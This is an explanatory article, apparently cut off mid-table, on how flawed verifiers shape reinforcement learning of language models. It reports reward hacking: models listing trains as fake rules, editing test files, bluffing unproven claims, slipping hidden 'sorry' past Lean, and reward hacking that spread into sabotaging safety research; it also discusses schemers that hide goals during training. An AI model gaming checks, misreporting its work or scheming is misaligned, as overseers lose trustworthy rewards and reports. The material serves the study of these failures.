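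The exact shortest description is also impossible to compute in general, so, as *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out, any actual predictor must correspond to some computable measure of description length. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried several measures, including compressed length, the size of the smallest logical formula for a function, and how often a function's answer changes when an input changes. All of them correlated with a function's probability, but they sometimes classed different functions as simple.

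Parity shows how far the measures can differ. Its two-state machine has a short description, but changing any single bit of the input always changes the answer. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved that very wide random networks favour functions that are much less sensitive. For strings of n bits, the nearest input with a different answer is on average at least

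√(n / (2π ln n))

bit changes away. For n = 1,000 this is about 4.8, compared with 1 for parity. Parity is therefore simple as a program and complicated by the standard of these networks. All 30 of He and colleagues' recurrent networks learned it, perhaps because reading one bit at a time suits a running odd-or-even value. A claim that training favours the simplest solution needs to specify the architecture and the measure.

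### Counting possible goals

Some arguments about dangerous AI also begin with solutions that earn equal reward. A schemer is a model that hides goals its developers didn't intend and behaves well in training so that it can pursue them later. In a 2023 report, Joe Carlsmith examined whether ordinary training might produce one. Part of the case that it might is a counting argument. The forum post *Counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X.

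A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would help with most of them. A non-schemer's goals have to fit the developers' intentions much more closely, so there are more possible schemers. By this argument, if all these models earn the same reward, training will probably produce a schemer.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that the same reasoning predicts neural networks will always fail on new data, because most functions that fit a training set are wrong elsewhere. In the experiment with 64 training inputs, only one of the 2 × 10¹⁹ functions that fit them is right on every other input. If all those functions were equally likely, networks would perform at chance on the other inputs, but trained networks did much better on simple targets.

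This is a strong objection to treating every goal as equally likely, but a weaker one to the looser argument that many kinds of schemer could earn full reward, and that we should take scheming seriously until somebody gives a reason to rule it out. Defenders add that networks avoid overfitting partly because researchers spent years finding ways to prevent it, and that nobody has comparable experience with scheming. Valle Pérez and colleagues' work counts against part of this defence, since networks often do well on new data without any explicit technique to prevent overfitting.

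Neither side can settle the question by counting goals. The answer depends on how much of the weight space each kind of model occupies and how easily training reaches it, and nobody has measured either for schemers. Simplicity could favour or disfavour schemers, since a schemer's goal might be short to describe, but the model also has to recognise training and work out how to behave in it. The coin-collecting agent is a small piece of evidence. It learned something its designers didn't intend, as the counting argument would suggest, but that was a simple habit closely tied to the reward rather than an arbitrary goal.

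### How the task and the bias combine

Asking whether the task or the bias determines the solution is a bit like asking whether the questions or the applicants determine who passes an exam. The task sets the candidates, and the bias ranks them. Mingard and colleagues' calculation makes this precise for functions. On average, a function's probability after training on m examples is roughly proportional to

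P(f) × (1 − ε)^m

where P(f) is its probability under random weights and ε is the fraction of inputs on which it is wrong.

Suppose an incorrect function fails on 10% of inputs but is 20 bits simpler than the correct one. If a = 1 and both are as probable as the bound allows, the incorrect function is about a million times as probable as the correct one before testing. Its chance of passing 64 random tests is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.12%, so if it passes them, it is still about 1,200 times as probable. The two become equally probable after about 132 tests. Further tests favour the correct function, and the bias matters progressively less.

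The task can also change what the bias favours. In the grokking example, with the same weight-decay penalty, memorising needed smaller weights than the general circuit when there were 30 training examples, but larger weights when there were 1,000. So besides removing wrong answers, adding examples can change which of two circuits training strengthens, even when both answer every example correctly.

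If a function makes errors only on inputs that the verifier never draws, ε is zero on the tested inputs, and the function keeps its full starting advantage however many tests it passes. Tests also can't distinguish between two algorithms that compute the same function, so any preference between them has to come from the architecture, the optimiser, the starting weights or a penalty on something other than errors.

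## Training experiments with tests that accept wrong outputs

To measure how a verifier's flaws affect training, researchers train a model using a verifier with a known flaw and also score the model's outputs with a stricter check that doesn't influence training. If they also train a second copy of the model with the stricter check as its verifier, they can see what difference the flaw makes.

### Listing trains instead of finding a rule

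In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The verifier applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and accepts the rule if it gives every train the correct label.

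The test also accepts a list in place of a rule, so a model can write that trains 0, 3 and 7 are eastbound. This gives the right labels for this puzzle but is useless for any other train. Some models wrote the list in the form of a rule, defining an eastbound train as one that contains any of several named cars, such as car 0 or car 10, and naming enough cars to cover every eastbound train in the puzzle.

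To detect such shortcuts, the researchers rename the trains and cars but keep their colours and other properties. The rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails because those names no longer exist. An output counts as a shortcut if it passes before the renaming and fails afterwards. The check needs only the output, so it works on models whose weights are private.

Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort (the paper's breakdown by difficulty adds up to 83). It also found more real rules when it reasoned for longer, and its accuracy on the hardest quarter of the puzzles rose from 8% to 44%. Across all models, 458 shortcuts appeared in the harder half of the puzzles and 40 in the easier half.

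None of the models without RLVR took shortcuts. This doesn't establish that RLVR causes shortcuts, because the models differ in many other ways and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Two open models trained with RLVR, Olmo 3 7B and 32B, also took none, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which was trained with RLVR for longer, took 13.

Helff and colleagues got better evidence from a training experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary verifier and one with a verifier that renames the objects first, and scored both copies with both verifiers, out of a maximum reward of 10. For the copy trained with the ordinary verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that the ordinary score kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. For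 the copy trained with renaming, the two scores stayed almost equal. There was only one run per verifier, so we can't tell how much the gap varies by chance.

The stricter verifier removed this shortcut, but it would still accept some rules that don't generalise. A rule could describe each eastbound train by its complete set of properties, and it would still pass after the renaming as long as no westbound train had the same properties. Such a rule would usually fail when tested on new trains.

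Neither verifier reveals whether a model that wrote a list had first looked for a rule and failed to find one.

### Weak tests that changed little

The flaw in the train puzzle tests is unusually convenient because one trick works on every puzzle. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied the less convenient flaws of an ordinary test suite. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the design and the main criteria before collecting the data.

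The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about 3 tests each. MBPP+ adds about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 problems for 400 steps. Five runs used the original tests as the verifier and five used only the extra tests.

The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than the runs with the extra tests. Zhang tested all the models on 292 held-out problems, scored with the extra tests. The models trained on the extra tests were ahead by 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75. Zhang had decided in advance to count a difference below 1.5 points as small. Both groups did slightly better than the original model. The original tests therefore made the models' progress look larger than it was, but did little harm to what the models learned.

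During training, 2,821 programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang examined all of them and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of problems such as faulty extra tests, invalid test inputs or time limits. The estimate was initially 68.84% but fell as Zhang found more of these problems. The uncertainty range for the 47.57% figure is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the errors cluster on a small number of tasks. In two other model families, the confirmed shares were 45.37% and 62.78%.

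The share of accepted programs that failed an extra test was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. It should have grown if training had taught the model to exploit the tests. This share is close to the hacked share in Moya and colleagues' theory, but it also includes correct programs that a faulty extra test rejected. The acceptance rate rose while the share stayed about the same, so correct outputs became more common too.

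Other evidence suggests that training mostly selected errors that the model already made:

- Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem and measured how often those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This predicted which problems would produce accepted errors during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.
- Zhang looked at 11 problems where errors kept recurring. On 9 of them, accepted errors from untrained models gave the characteristic wrong output at least as often as those from trained models.
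- On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on a single trick.

The reward calculation helps explain why errors didn't spread. Programs that passed got the same score whether they were correct or wrong, so errors got all the positive feedback only when every passing program in a group of eight for the same problem was wrong. This happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program.

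Zhang also trained the two other model families for 800 steps, and the share of errors still didn't grow. The evidence is good for one family, but for the other the experiment could easily have missed a rise of about four percentage points.

Better tests removed most of the inflation in reward but made little difference to the models' ability. Zhang also checked whether training had made wrong programs more probable relative to correct ones and detected no effect, but this check also measured outputs rather than internals.

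### Why the results differ

Helff and colleagues' model was about five times as large as Zhang's, so it may have been better at discovering shortcuts. Training length is a less likely explanation, because their gap opened after 250 steps and Zhang saw no growth in 800. But steps in different experiments can involve different amounts of training, and each of Helff and colleagues' runs used 64 high-end processors for about two days.

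The type of flaw probably matters more. Listing the trains works on every train puzzle, so rewarding a list on one puzzle makes the model more likely to write lists on all the others. A wrong Python program usually passes only the tests for its own problem, so learning to write it doesn't help with the next one. Listing trains is also much easier than finding a difficult rule, whereas most of the wrong Python programs look like genuine attempts at a correct solution that contain a mistake. Nobody has yet tested these explanations by varying one difference at a time.

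Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared different verifier flaws in one set of experiments. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly affected the final result. When the verifier accepted answers that were only approximately right, the model soon learned to produce them. By about step 50 almost every output earned a reward, and learning stalled.

The researchers also tried verifiers that wrongly rewarded any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", performance levelled off lower than usual, but when it was "python", performance fell almost to zero. Another consistent flaw, which the model had almost no way to exploit, only delayed training. The number of errors a verifier accepts is therefore a poor guide to the damage, which also depends on how easily the model can find those errors and repeat them on other questions.

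### Finding loose tests before training

Zhang's 16 samples per problem helped find weak tests in advance with little effort. In a larger audit, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined two public collections of coding tasks. Zhang reports that the tests for between 25% and 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Rajan also cites an audit of 1,968 command-line tasks in which automated attackers found ways to exploit 323.

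Fuzzing tests a verifier by generating many deliberately awkward outputs and checking which ones it accepts. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, started with a maths verifier that accepted the first number anywhere in a response as the answer. It passed 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28, and a tighter numerical comparison reduced it to zero.

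Ray tested the original verifier with a simple search through ready-made responses, without training a language model. In 94 of 100 trials, the search needed at most two attempts to find a wrong response that the verifier accepted.

Stricter verifiers can also reject good work. In Ray's tests of existing software, one maths checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. A stricter one accepted none, but it could read only 76 of the full set of 100 responses, while the first could read 90. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that 55% of the software-repair tasks its researchers judged had a test that rejected correct fixes. Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two other benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks. These gains are larger than Zhang's, which suggests that rejecting good solutions can do more harm than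 accepting some bad ones, although the models and tasks were different. The study does not establish how best to remove accepted errors.

Automated test writing has not solved the problem of tests that accept wrong outputs. Rajan cites a study in which only 9.21% of the test suites written by language models both accepted the correct repairs and rejected the incorrect ones.

### Rewarding reasons as well as answers

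Even a perfect test of a model's answer doesn't check the reasons for it. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can score the reasons exactly. The model is given a policy and a request for access to a computer system. The request has ten features, such as the user's role and the type of tool. The model has to state whether the policy allows or blocks the request, and which features determine that decision.

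There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can compute the decision for every one. It can then find each minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of features that settles the decision regardless of the other features, but no longer does if any feature is removed from the set.

The exact reward combines two quantities. Precision, P, is the fraction of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason. Recall, R, is the largest fraction of any single minimal reason that the explanation covers. Apart from penalties for excessive length and wrong decisions, the score is

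2PR / (P + R)

If three features determine the decision and the model cites those three plus five irrelevant ones, then P = 3/8 and R = 1, so the score is about 0.55. Citing only the three relevant features would score 1.

The researchers trained a model with 4 billion weights for 150 steps, using either the exact reward or one of seven flawed versions. The model's true score before training was 0.73. Where the table gives two values, they come from runs with different random seeds.

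| Verifier used in training | Flaw | True score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | none | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Are the cited features sufficient? | ignores irrelevant additions | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Recall only | ignores irrelevant additions | 0.69 |
| Decision only | ignores the reasons | 0.71 |
| Random errors | misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Grouped features | confuses similar features | 0.84, 0.81 |
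| Outdated policy | lacks one rule | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Language-model judge | misreads some explanations | 0.87 |

The model learned to pad its explanations when trained with the two verifiers that ignored irrelevant additions. In one of the runs that rewarded sufficiency, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. When the reward depended only on the decision, the model soon made the right decision in every sampled output, so it had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. Random errors weakened the training signal but didn't encourage any particular trick. The last three verifiers did little or no harm because they usually still ranked better explanations above worse ones.

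The researchers measured this ranking ability before training by calculating how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. The rate was 50.4% for the decision-only verifier, no better than chance, and 20.8% for the one that checked sufficiency. This rate, together with whether a verifier tended to score too high or too low, predicted the broad type of result but did not reliably predict the amount of damage. In ten further runs with different software and models, rewarding sufficiency always led to a lower true score than the exact reward did, but the loss was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally. The researchers could not explain why the loss was smaller.

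A better verifier clearly improved the explanations here, though even the exact score can be high for padded explanations. On real access policies, the model that padded its explanations had the highest average score, because citing almost every feature lowers precision only slightly when many of them matter.

More importantly, the exact reward checks the reasons for the policy's decision, not how the network produces its output. The network could use one method to reach its decision and another to name the right features.

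### The same verifier after different earlier training

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a model must use arithmetic to combine a set of numbers into a target. The model earns the training reward if a test passes, but it can edit both the file that contains the problem and the file that contains the test. It can therefore earn the reward by solving the problem or by altering either file. A hidden check determines whether it solved the original problem.

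Of eight models trained on this task by reinforcement learning alone, two learned to tamper with the files, and the others mostly got better at the arithmetic. The verifier was the same for all of them, so the difference must come from the models or from chance.

Khalifa and colleagues then changed the training that came before reinforcement learning, having the models imitate about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, involved tampering. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to tamper before, now tampered on more than 96% of problems in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B still almost never tampered.

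The researchers also removed the tampering examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning with the Qwen model. Tampering stayed close to zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems. A small change in the starting point determined which of two rewarded behaviours training strengthened. Similarly, Li and colleagues found in their work on shuffles that earlier training on parity changed which algorithm a model learned.

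Earlier training may also influence how a model tampers. The Qwen model that had imitated o4-mini almost always changed the test file. A smaller Qwen model that learned to tamper through reinforcement learning alone changed the problem instead. This comparison is only suggestive because the models also differ in size.

The behavior also spread to ordinary programming tasks with visible and hidden tests. Among the larger Qwen model's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that looked like cheating rose from 3% before the two stages of training to 38% afterwards. The suspect solutions typically relied on the expected answers in the visible tests. Because this method differs from editing a file, Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a general tendency to exploit tests. The percentages are approximate because another language model classified the solutions, and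 its judgments didn't always match those of human reviewers.

Better protection would close the original loophole. Penalising tampering during training reduced it and let the model's real performance recover. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same task and added a set of demonstrations, 10% of which involved tampering. A model trained only on the flawed reward quickly learned to exploit it. Adding a learned reward for resembling the demonstrations almost eliminated this exploitation and brought accuracy close to that of a model trained on the true reward.

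A model that edits the test must be doing something different from one that solves the arithmetic, but even the true reward doesn't determine how the second model searches for the right combination.

### When the prompt permits the hack

Two models rewarded for the same hack can still behave differently in other situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises an experiment published by MacDiarmid and colleagues in November 2025. Models that learned to exploit coding tests also became more likely to reason about harmful goals and to sabotage safety research. When the training prompt described exploiting the tests as acceptable, the models still learned to do it, but the wider misbehaviour did not develop.

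Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems. They made some of the tests wrong so that the model would have to exploit a loophole to pass. All the prompts included hints about the loopholes, and some also stated that using them was acceptable. The researchers then tested the trained models in other situations, including one where a model could frame a colleague to expand its influence.

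Models that learned to hack without permission became more misaligned on these tests, while those that learned to hack with permission scored about the same as models that never learned to hack.

The researchers also tried giving the model permission in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws, then ran the same reinforcement learning without a permissive prompt. The documents seemed to work at first, because the model spoke favourably of hacking even when challenged. But this favourable opinion did not prevent misalignment after reinforcement learning. The model's misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 in different runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had hacked without permission or the documents.

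The evidence for the prompt's effect is mixed. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports an attempted replication at the UK AI Security Institute. A prompt that asked the model to hack produced the highest average misalignment, the opposite of what the earlier result would suggest. Golechha and colleagues say this result is hard to interpret because misalignment rates were low and error bars were wide.

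Jose and Stastny suggest that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour. Rewarding a hack may strengthen that association, unless the prompt gives the hack a more innocent meaning. The accepted errors in Zhang's experiment were ordinary mistakes, not attempts to cheat. This could explain why they seemed harmless, but neither study tested this explanation.

The prompt is part of the training input, so the models did not have identical training, but the verifier checked only their programs and gave the same reward for the same hack. Models that later respond differently to the same situation must differ internally, although these experiments don't identify where. Repairing the tests prevented Jose and Stastny's models from learning to hack, and without the artificial documents the models' misalignment did not rise.

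## Proof checkers and what a valid proof leaves open

A proof checker is the strictest verifier in common use, because it can check an argument that covers infinitely many cases. Lean's kernel does this by type checking. It treats a theorem as a type and a proof as an object, and accepts the proof if the object has that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When a longer proof applies this function to an input, the kernel checks that the input is a proof of A.

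The kernel is small enough for people to inspect closely. In a discussion with Philogy and Srinivas (2024), Henrik Böving estimates that it has a couple of thousand lines of C++, and adds that users can run the same proof through other kernels to see whether they agree. If the kernel has no bugs and Lean's logic is consistent, it can't accept a proof of a false statement. Accepted outputs and correct outputs are therefore nearly the same, but how a model found its proof remains an open question.

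### Two proofs of one theorem

For every whole number n from 0 to 100, twice the sum of the numbers from 1 to n equals n(n+1). One way to prove this is to calculate both sides for all 101 values. Lean has a tactic for this, `decide`. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes the tactic as evaluating whether a statement is true and turning a positive result into a proof.

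The other proof uses induction. At n = 0, both sides are 0. If the equation holds for n, moving to n+1 adds 2(n+1) to the left side, which gives n(n+1) + 2(n+1) = (n+1)(n+2). That is the formula for n+1, so the equation holds for every n, including those up to 100.

The kernel accepts both proofs, so a verifier based on it gives them the same reward. Only the proof by induction extends beyond the limit. Raising the limit to 1,000 adds 900 calculations to the case-by-case proof, which would never finish without a limit.

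Checking cases can even prove a claim where no general argument exists. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, and testing those 40 numbers proves it. The pattern fails at n = 40, where the result is 1,681, or 41 × 41.

Unlike a bare answer, a written proof shows which of these methods it uses. A developer can also rule out case checking by removing the bound from the theorem. But this restricts only the proof, and the network that wrote it may have reproduced the induction from a textbook.

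Sometimes a proof contains hardly any reasoning. *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026) prints two accepted proofs that if n leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7, then 5n leaves a remainder of 4. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, wrote a single command, `omega`, which runs a ready-made procedure for such arithmetic. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model specialised for Lean, wrote a series of nested intermediate claims, several of which repeat the theorem. The innermost claim replaces n with its remainder, so that 5 × 5 = 25 leaves a remainder of 4. Lean did all the arithmetic in Claude's proof, so that proof is no evidence that the network could do it.

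### The search behind the proof

A finished proof also omits the failed attempts that came before it. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes training a theorem prover on 256 theorems at a time. The prover attempted 32 proofs of each theorem, and its reward depended on whether Lean accepted or rejected each attempt.

In one of its two modes, the model first writes a plan that divides the theorem into lemmas, or smaller claims, and then writes the Lean proof. The researchers noticed that the proofs often departed from the plans, which Lean couldn't correct because it checks only the proof. Early in training, they therefore added a second reward that compared only the text of the plan and the proof, and penalised proofs for leaving out planned lemmas. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems.

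Trained provers find different proofs from people. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), a model called AutoReal-Prover used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove 341 theorems about seL4, the core of an operating system. About 94% of its proofs differed from the human-written ones, although both averaged about six proof methods. The model therefore wasn't simply copying, but proofs with different text can still share the same central idea.

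A single prover may have a much narrower range. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, an earlier model, solved 38 theorems with 16 attempts at each, 42 with 32 attempts, and still 42 with 64. Giving the model varied proof skeletons continued to produce new solutions, so some of the remaining theorems were within its reach. Using paraphrases and irrelevant comments as controls, the researchers concluded that the structure of the skeletons made the difference. The checker would have accepted any valid proof, so its rules don't explain why the model kept to a few strategies. Training may have strengthened strategies that were already common, but these counts don't show whether the model already had those habits before reinforcement learning.

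### Formal statements that miss the point

The kernel can't detect a badly translated statement, and widely used benchmarks contain such statements. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) searched 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, for signs of bad translation. Their programs produced 4,833 findings and proved about 400 to be real faults, such as false theorems. The rest include warnings that may be harmless, and many versions overlap, so these numbers aren't error rates.

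Some faults make a problem easier. One translation kept an inequality but dropped the instruction to determine when the two sides are equal. Another problem assumed that N was the smallest period of a repeating sequence, but its definition made every smaller number a period too. These assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model could prove the theorem without reasoning about the sequence.

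Other faults make a problem impossible to prove. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A translator might write (a − b) + b = a, which is true for integers but false for natural numbers in Lean. If a = 2 and b = 3, the left side equals 3, not 2.

These two kinds of fault should affect training differently. If a statement is false, every attempt gets a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from it. If the assumptions contradict each other, the verifier can reward the model for finding the contradiction, and the model might then look for contradictions in other theorems.

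### Faults in the surrounding software

The kernel protects against false proofs only if the surrounding software runs it on the proof. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) describes at least three invalid proofs by DeepSeek's provers that passed because of a fault in Lean 4.9.0. The proofs used `apply?`, a tactic that searches Lean's library for a useful result. If the search fails, `apply?` inserts `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing part of the proof. Lean normally warns about `sorry`, but when the proof also contained a certain change of type, Lean gave no warning, didn't record the theorem, and never sent the proof to the kernel.

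The problem became public quickly. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, who suspected that some proofs of Putnam competition problems relied on a hidden `sorry`. According to *Prover Agent* (2025), the second version of DeepSeek's paper corrected the affected results. Lean's developers have also fixed the fault.

Reinforcement learning may have taught the model this trick, though no published comparison proves it. Like listing the trains in Helff and colleagues' puzzles, the trick could work on many problems. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the smaller of DeepSeek's two provers, with 7 billion weights, learned to exploit `apply?` while the 671-billion-weight model did not. This would explain why the smaller model did better on some problems about cardinal numbers. Ren and colleagues gave both models the same reinforcement learning stage,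 so if *LeanTree* is right, the verifier alone didn't determine which model learned the trick.

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) shows another attempt by the smaller model. It looked like a proof by induction and compiled without errors, and a search for the word "sorry" found nothing. But the proof fell back on `apply?` if Lean's ordinary tactics failed on the inductive step. A list of the theorem's assumptions revealed that the step was missing.

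The Lean Language Reference recommends stronger checks for proofs that might be deceptive, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | catches unfinished proofs and ordinary bugs in tactics |
| List of axioms | reveals missing proofs in earlier theorems and extra assumptions |
| lean4checker | runs stored proofs through the kernel again |
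| comparator | builds the proof in isolation, compares its theorem with a trusted copy, and can use a second kernel |

Even comparator assumes that the trusted copy says what its author meant.

The kernel has had bugs too. The Lean Language Reference's release note *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* describes one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The bug could let the kernel accept a proof of any statement, but comparator blocked it. Three days later, according to a report quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The disproof exploited a different kernel bug, which comparator didn't block, according to the release note *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*. A second kernel, nanoda, didn't share that bug, but Kumar showed that a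 single proof could exploit both it and a separate bug in nanoda.

Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report. In September, the security company Trail of Bits showed a nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem bearing Lean's marks of approval. The company's *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the false approval to a function that cuts up text, not to the kernel. People found these faults with AI tools rather than by training a prover, but a model that found one by chance during training would earn the full reward.

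### Rewards for claims without proof

A reward can encourage false claims even when the checker works perfectly. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies rewards given for some claims without evidence. In programming, for example, a model that calls a faulty program correct is bluffing, and it gets the reward whenever the tests miss the fault.

The researchers reproduced this problem with logic puzzles that a program can solve exactly. Each puzzle has facts, rules and a goal. Suppose the facts are p1 and p2, one rule derives p3 from p1 and p2, and another derives p4 from p3. The goal, p4, is then derivable. If the last rule requires p6 instead of p3, and no fact or rule gives p6, the goal is not derivable.

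The model can answer DERIVABLE and give a proof, or answer UNDERIVABLE and give a closure, which is a list of everything that follows from the facts. The payments are:

| Model's answer | Goal is derivable | Goal is underivable |
|---|---|---|
| DERIVABLE, valid proof | 1 | impossible |
| DERIVABLE, no valid proof | b | b (a bluff) |
| UNDERIVABLE, valid closure | impossible | r |
| UNDERIVABLE, no valid closure | 0 | 0 |

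The checker can identify the row but not always the column. It cannot distinguish a failed proof of a derivable goal from a bluff, so both must receive the reward b. An incorrect closure and a wrong claim that a derivable goal is underivable must also receive the same reward as each other. Setting b to 0 would avoid rewarding bluffs here, and models trained that way stayed at least 90% honest. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately made b positive to imitate tasks where one verdict cannot be proved.

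On an underivable goal, a bluff always earns b. An honest attempt earns r only if the closure is valid, which happens with probability p, so its average reward is pr. The basic prediction is that honesty survives if

pr / b > 1

With p = 0.77 and b = 0.6, an r of 0.831 makes this ratio 1.07, and an r of 0.737 makes it 0.95.

Derivable goals complicate the prediction. On those goals DERIVABLE is the right verdict, and learning to give it there also makes the model more likely to give it where it is wrong. Under some simplifying assumptions, a training step increases honesty when

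p̃r / b > 1 + κ, where κ = sW₀c / (W₁b)

Here p̃ is the success rate on underivable goals, weighted toward those where the model still gives both verdicts. W₀ and W₁ measure how much the model's verdicts vary on derivable and underivable goals. The term c is the average reward the model loses by wrongly answering UNDERIVABLE, and s measures how strongly learning on derivable goals affects underivable ones. As the model settles on the right answer for derivable goals, W₀ and κ shrink, and the condition approaches the basic one.

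The researchers tested this on a model with 3 billion weights. They also trained copies with a "lottery", which rewarded the answer UNDERIVABLE at random with probability 0.77, regardless of the closure. The average reward was the same at the start, but better closures did not increase it. The table shows the share of underivable test puzzles that each model labeled UNDERIVABLE at the end of training.

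| pr/b | Trained with the checker | Trained with the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0%, 0% | 0% |
| 0.93 | 76%, 35% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 85%, 68%, 78%, 83% | 0%, 1%, 0%, 0% |
| 1.07 | 94%, 96% | 87% |

Some runs that started just below the threshold recovered because the checker rewarded valid closures and the model became better at writing them. At a starting ratio of 0.95, the model's success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which brought the ratio above 1 before honest attempts had disappeared. Across seven sets of conditions, including code and school mathematics, no run with a starting ratio above 1 ended in almost constant bluffing. However, many of the individual results come from a single run, and all the models were small.

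Earlier training could also change the outcome under the same reward. On harder puzzles, three runs from the original model ended between 20% and 47% honest, while three runs from a version first trained with b = 0 ended between 78% and 82%. That version started with a higher success rate and had already learned to handle derivable goals.

Raising the ratio r indefinitely isn't a solution. When r was 3, two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before reinforcement learning.

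Little published work examines the internals of models trained on proofs, but Bottman and Oblomkov examined those of ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. Before reinforcement learning, they had trained a probe on the original model's activity to distinguish derivable from underivable goals. When they applied the same probe to the collapsed models, it still scored the derivable goal higher in 92% to 99% of random pairs of one derivable and one underivable goal. The scores for underivable goals had shifted toward "derivable", so the probe's original cutoff misclassified most of them in many models. The models had still kept information about the right answer, though they almost never gave it. A model that had lost this information could have given the same verdicts and earned the same reward.

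## Answer matching and the reasoning before the answer

An answer matcher checks only the final answer, whereas a proof checker examines every step of a proof. A model usually writes a chain of thought, which is reasoning text, before its final answer. People can read this text, unlike the activity inside the network, and it can influence the answer because the model generates each new word from everything it has written so far. Although the matcher does not check the reasoning, rewarding the answer may still improve it.

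### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, so rewarding right answers mostly rewards correct reasoning. Let c be the share of outputs with correct reasoning, α the probability of a right answer after correct reasoning, and β the probability of a right answer after flawed reasoning. They assume that α > β, which they call the Logic Prior.

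Their Theorem 1 concerns Group Relative Policy Optimization, which scores each output against the others for the same question. If the group is large and contains both right and wrong answers, outputs with correct reasoning score above zero on average and those with flawed reasoning score below zero:

average score with correct reasoning = (1 − c)(α − β)/σ

average score with flawed reasoning = −c(α − β)/σ

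Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Wen and colleagues conclude that training steadily increases c.

Suppose 30 of 100 outputs have correct reasoning, and 27 of those reach the right answer. Of the 70 with flawed reasoning, 14 reach it by luck. The average reward is 0.41 and σ is 0.49, so each right answer scores +1.20 and each wrong one −0.83. The 14 lucky outputs score the same as the 27 with correct reasoning. But the other 56 flawed outputs score −0.83, so flawed reasoning averages −0.43, while correct reasoning averages +1.00.

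The result depends on the gap between α and β. In each row of this table, 30% of the outputs have correct reasoning.

| Right answers after correct reasoning (α) | Right answers after flawed reasoning (β) | Average score, correct reasoning | Average score, flawed reasoning |
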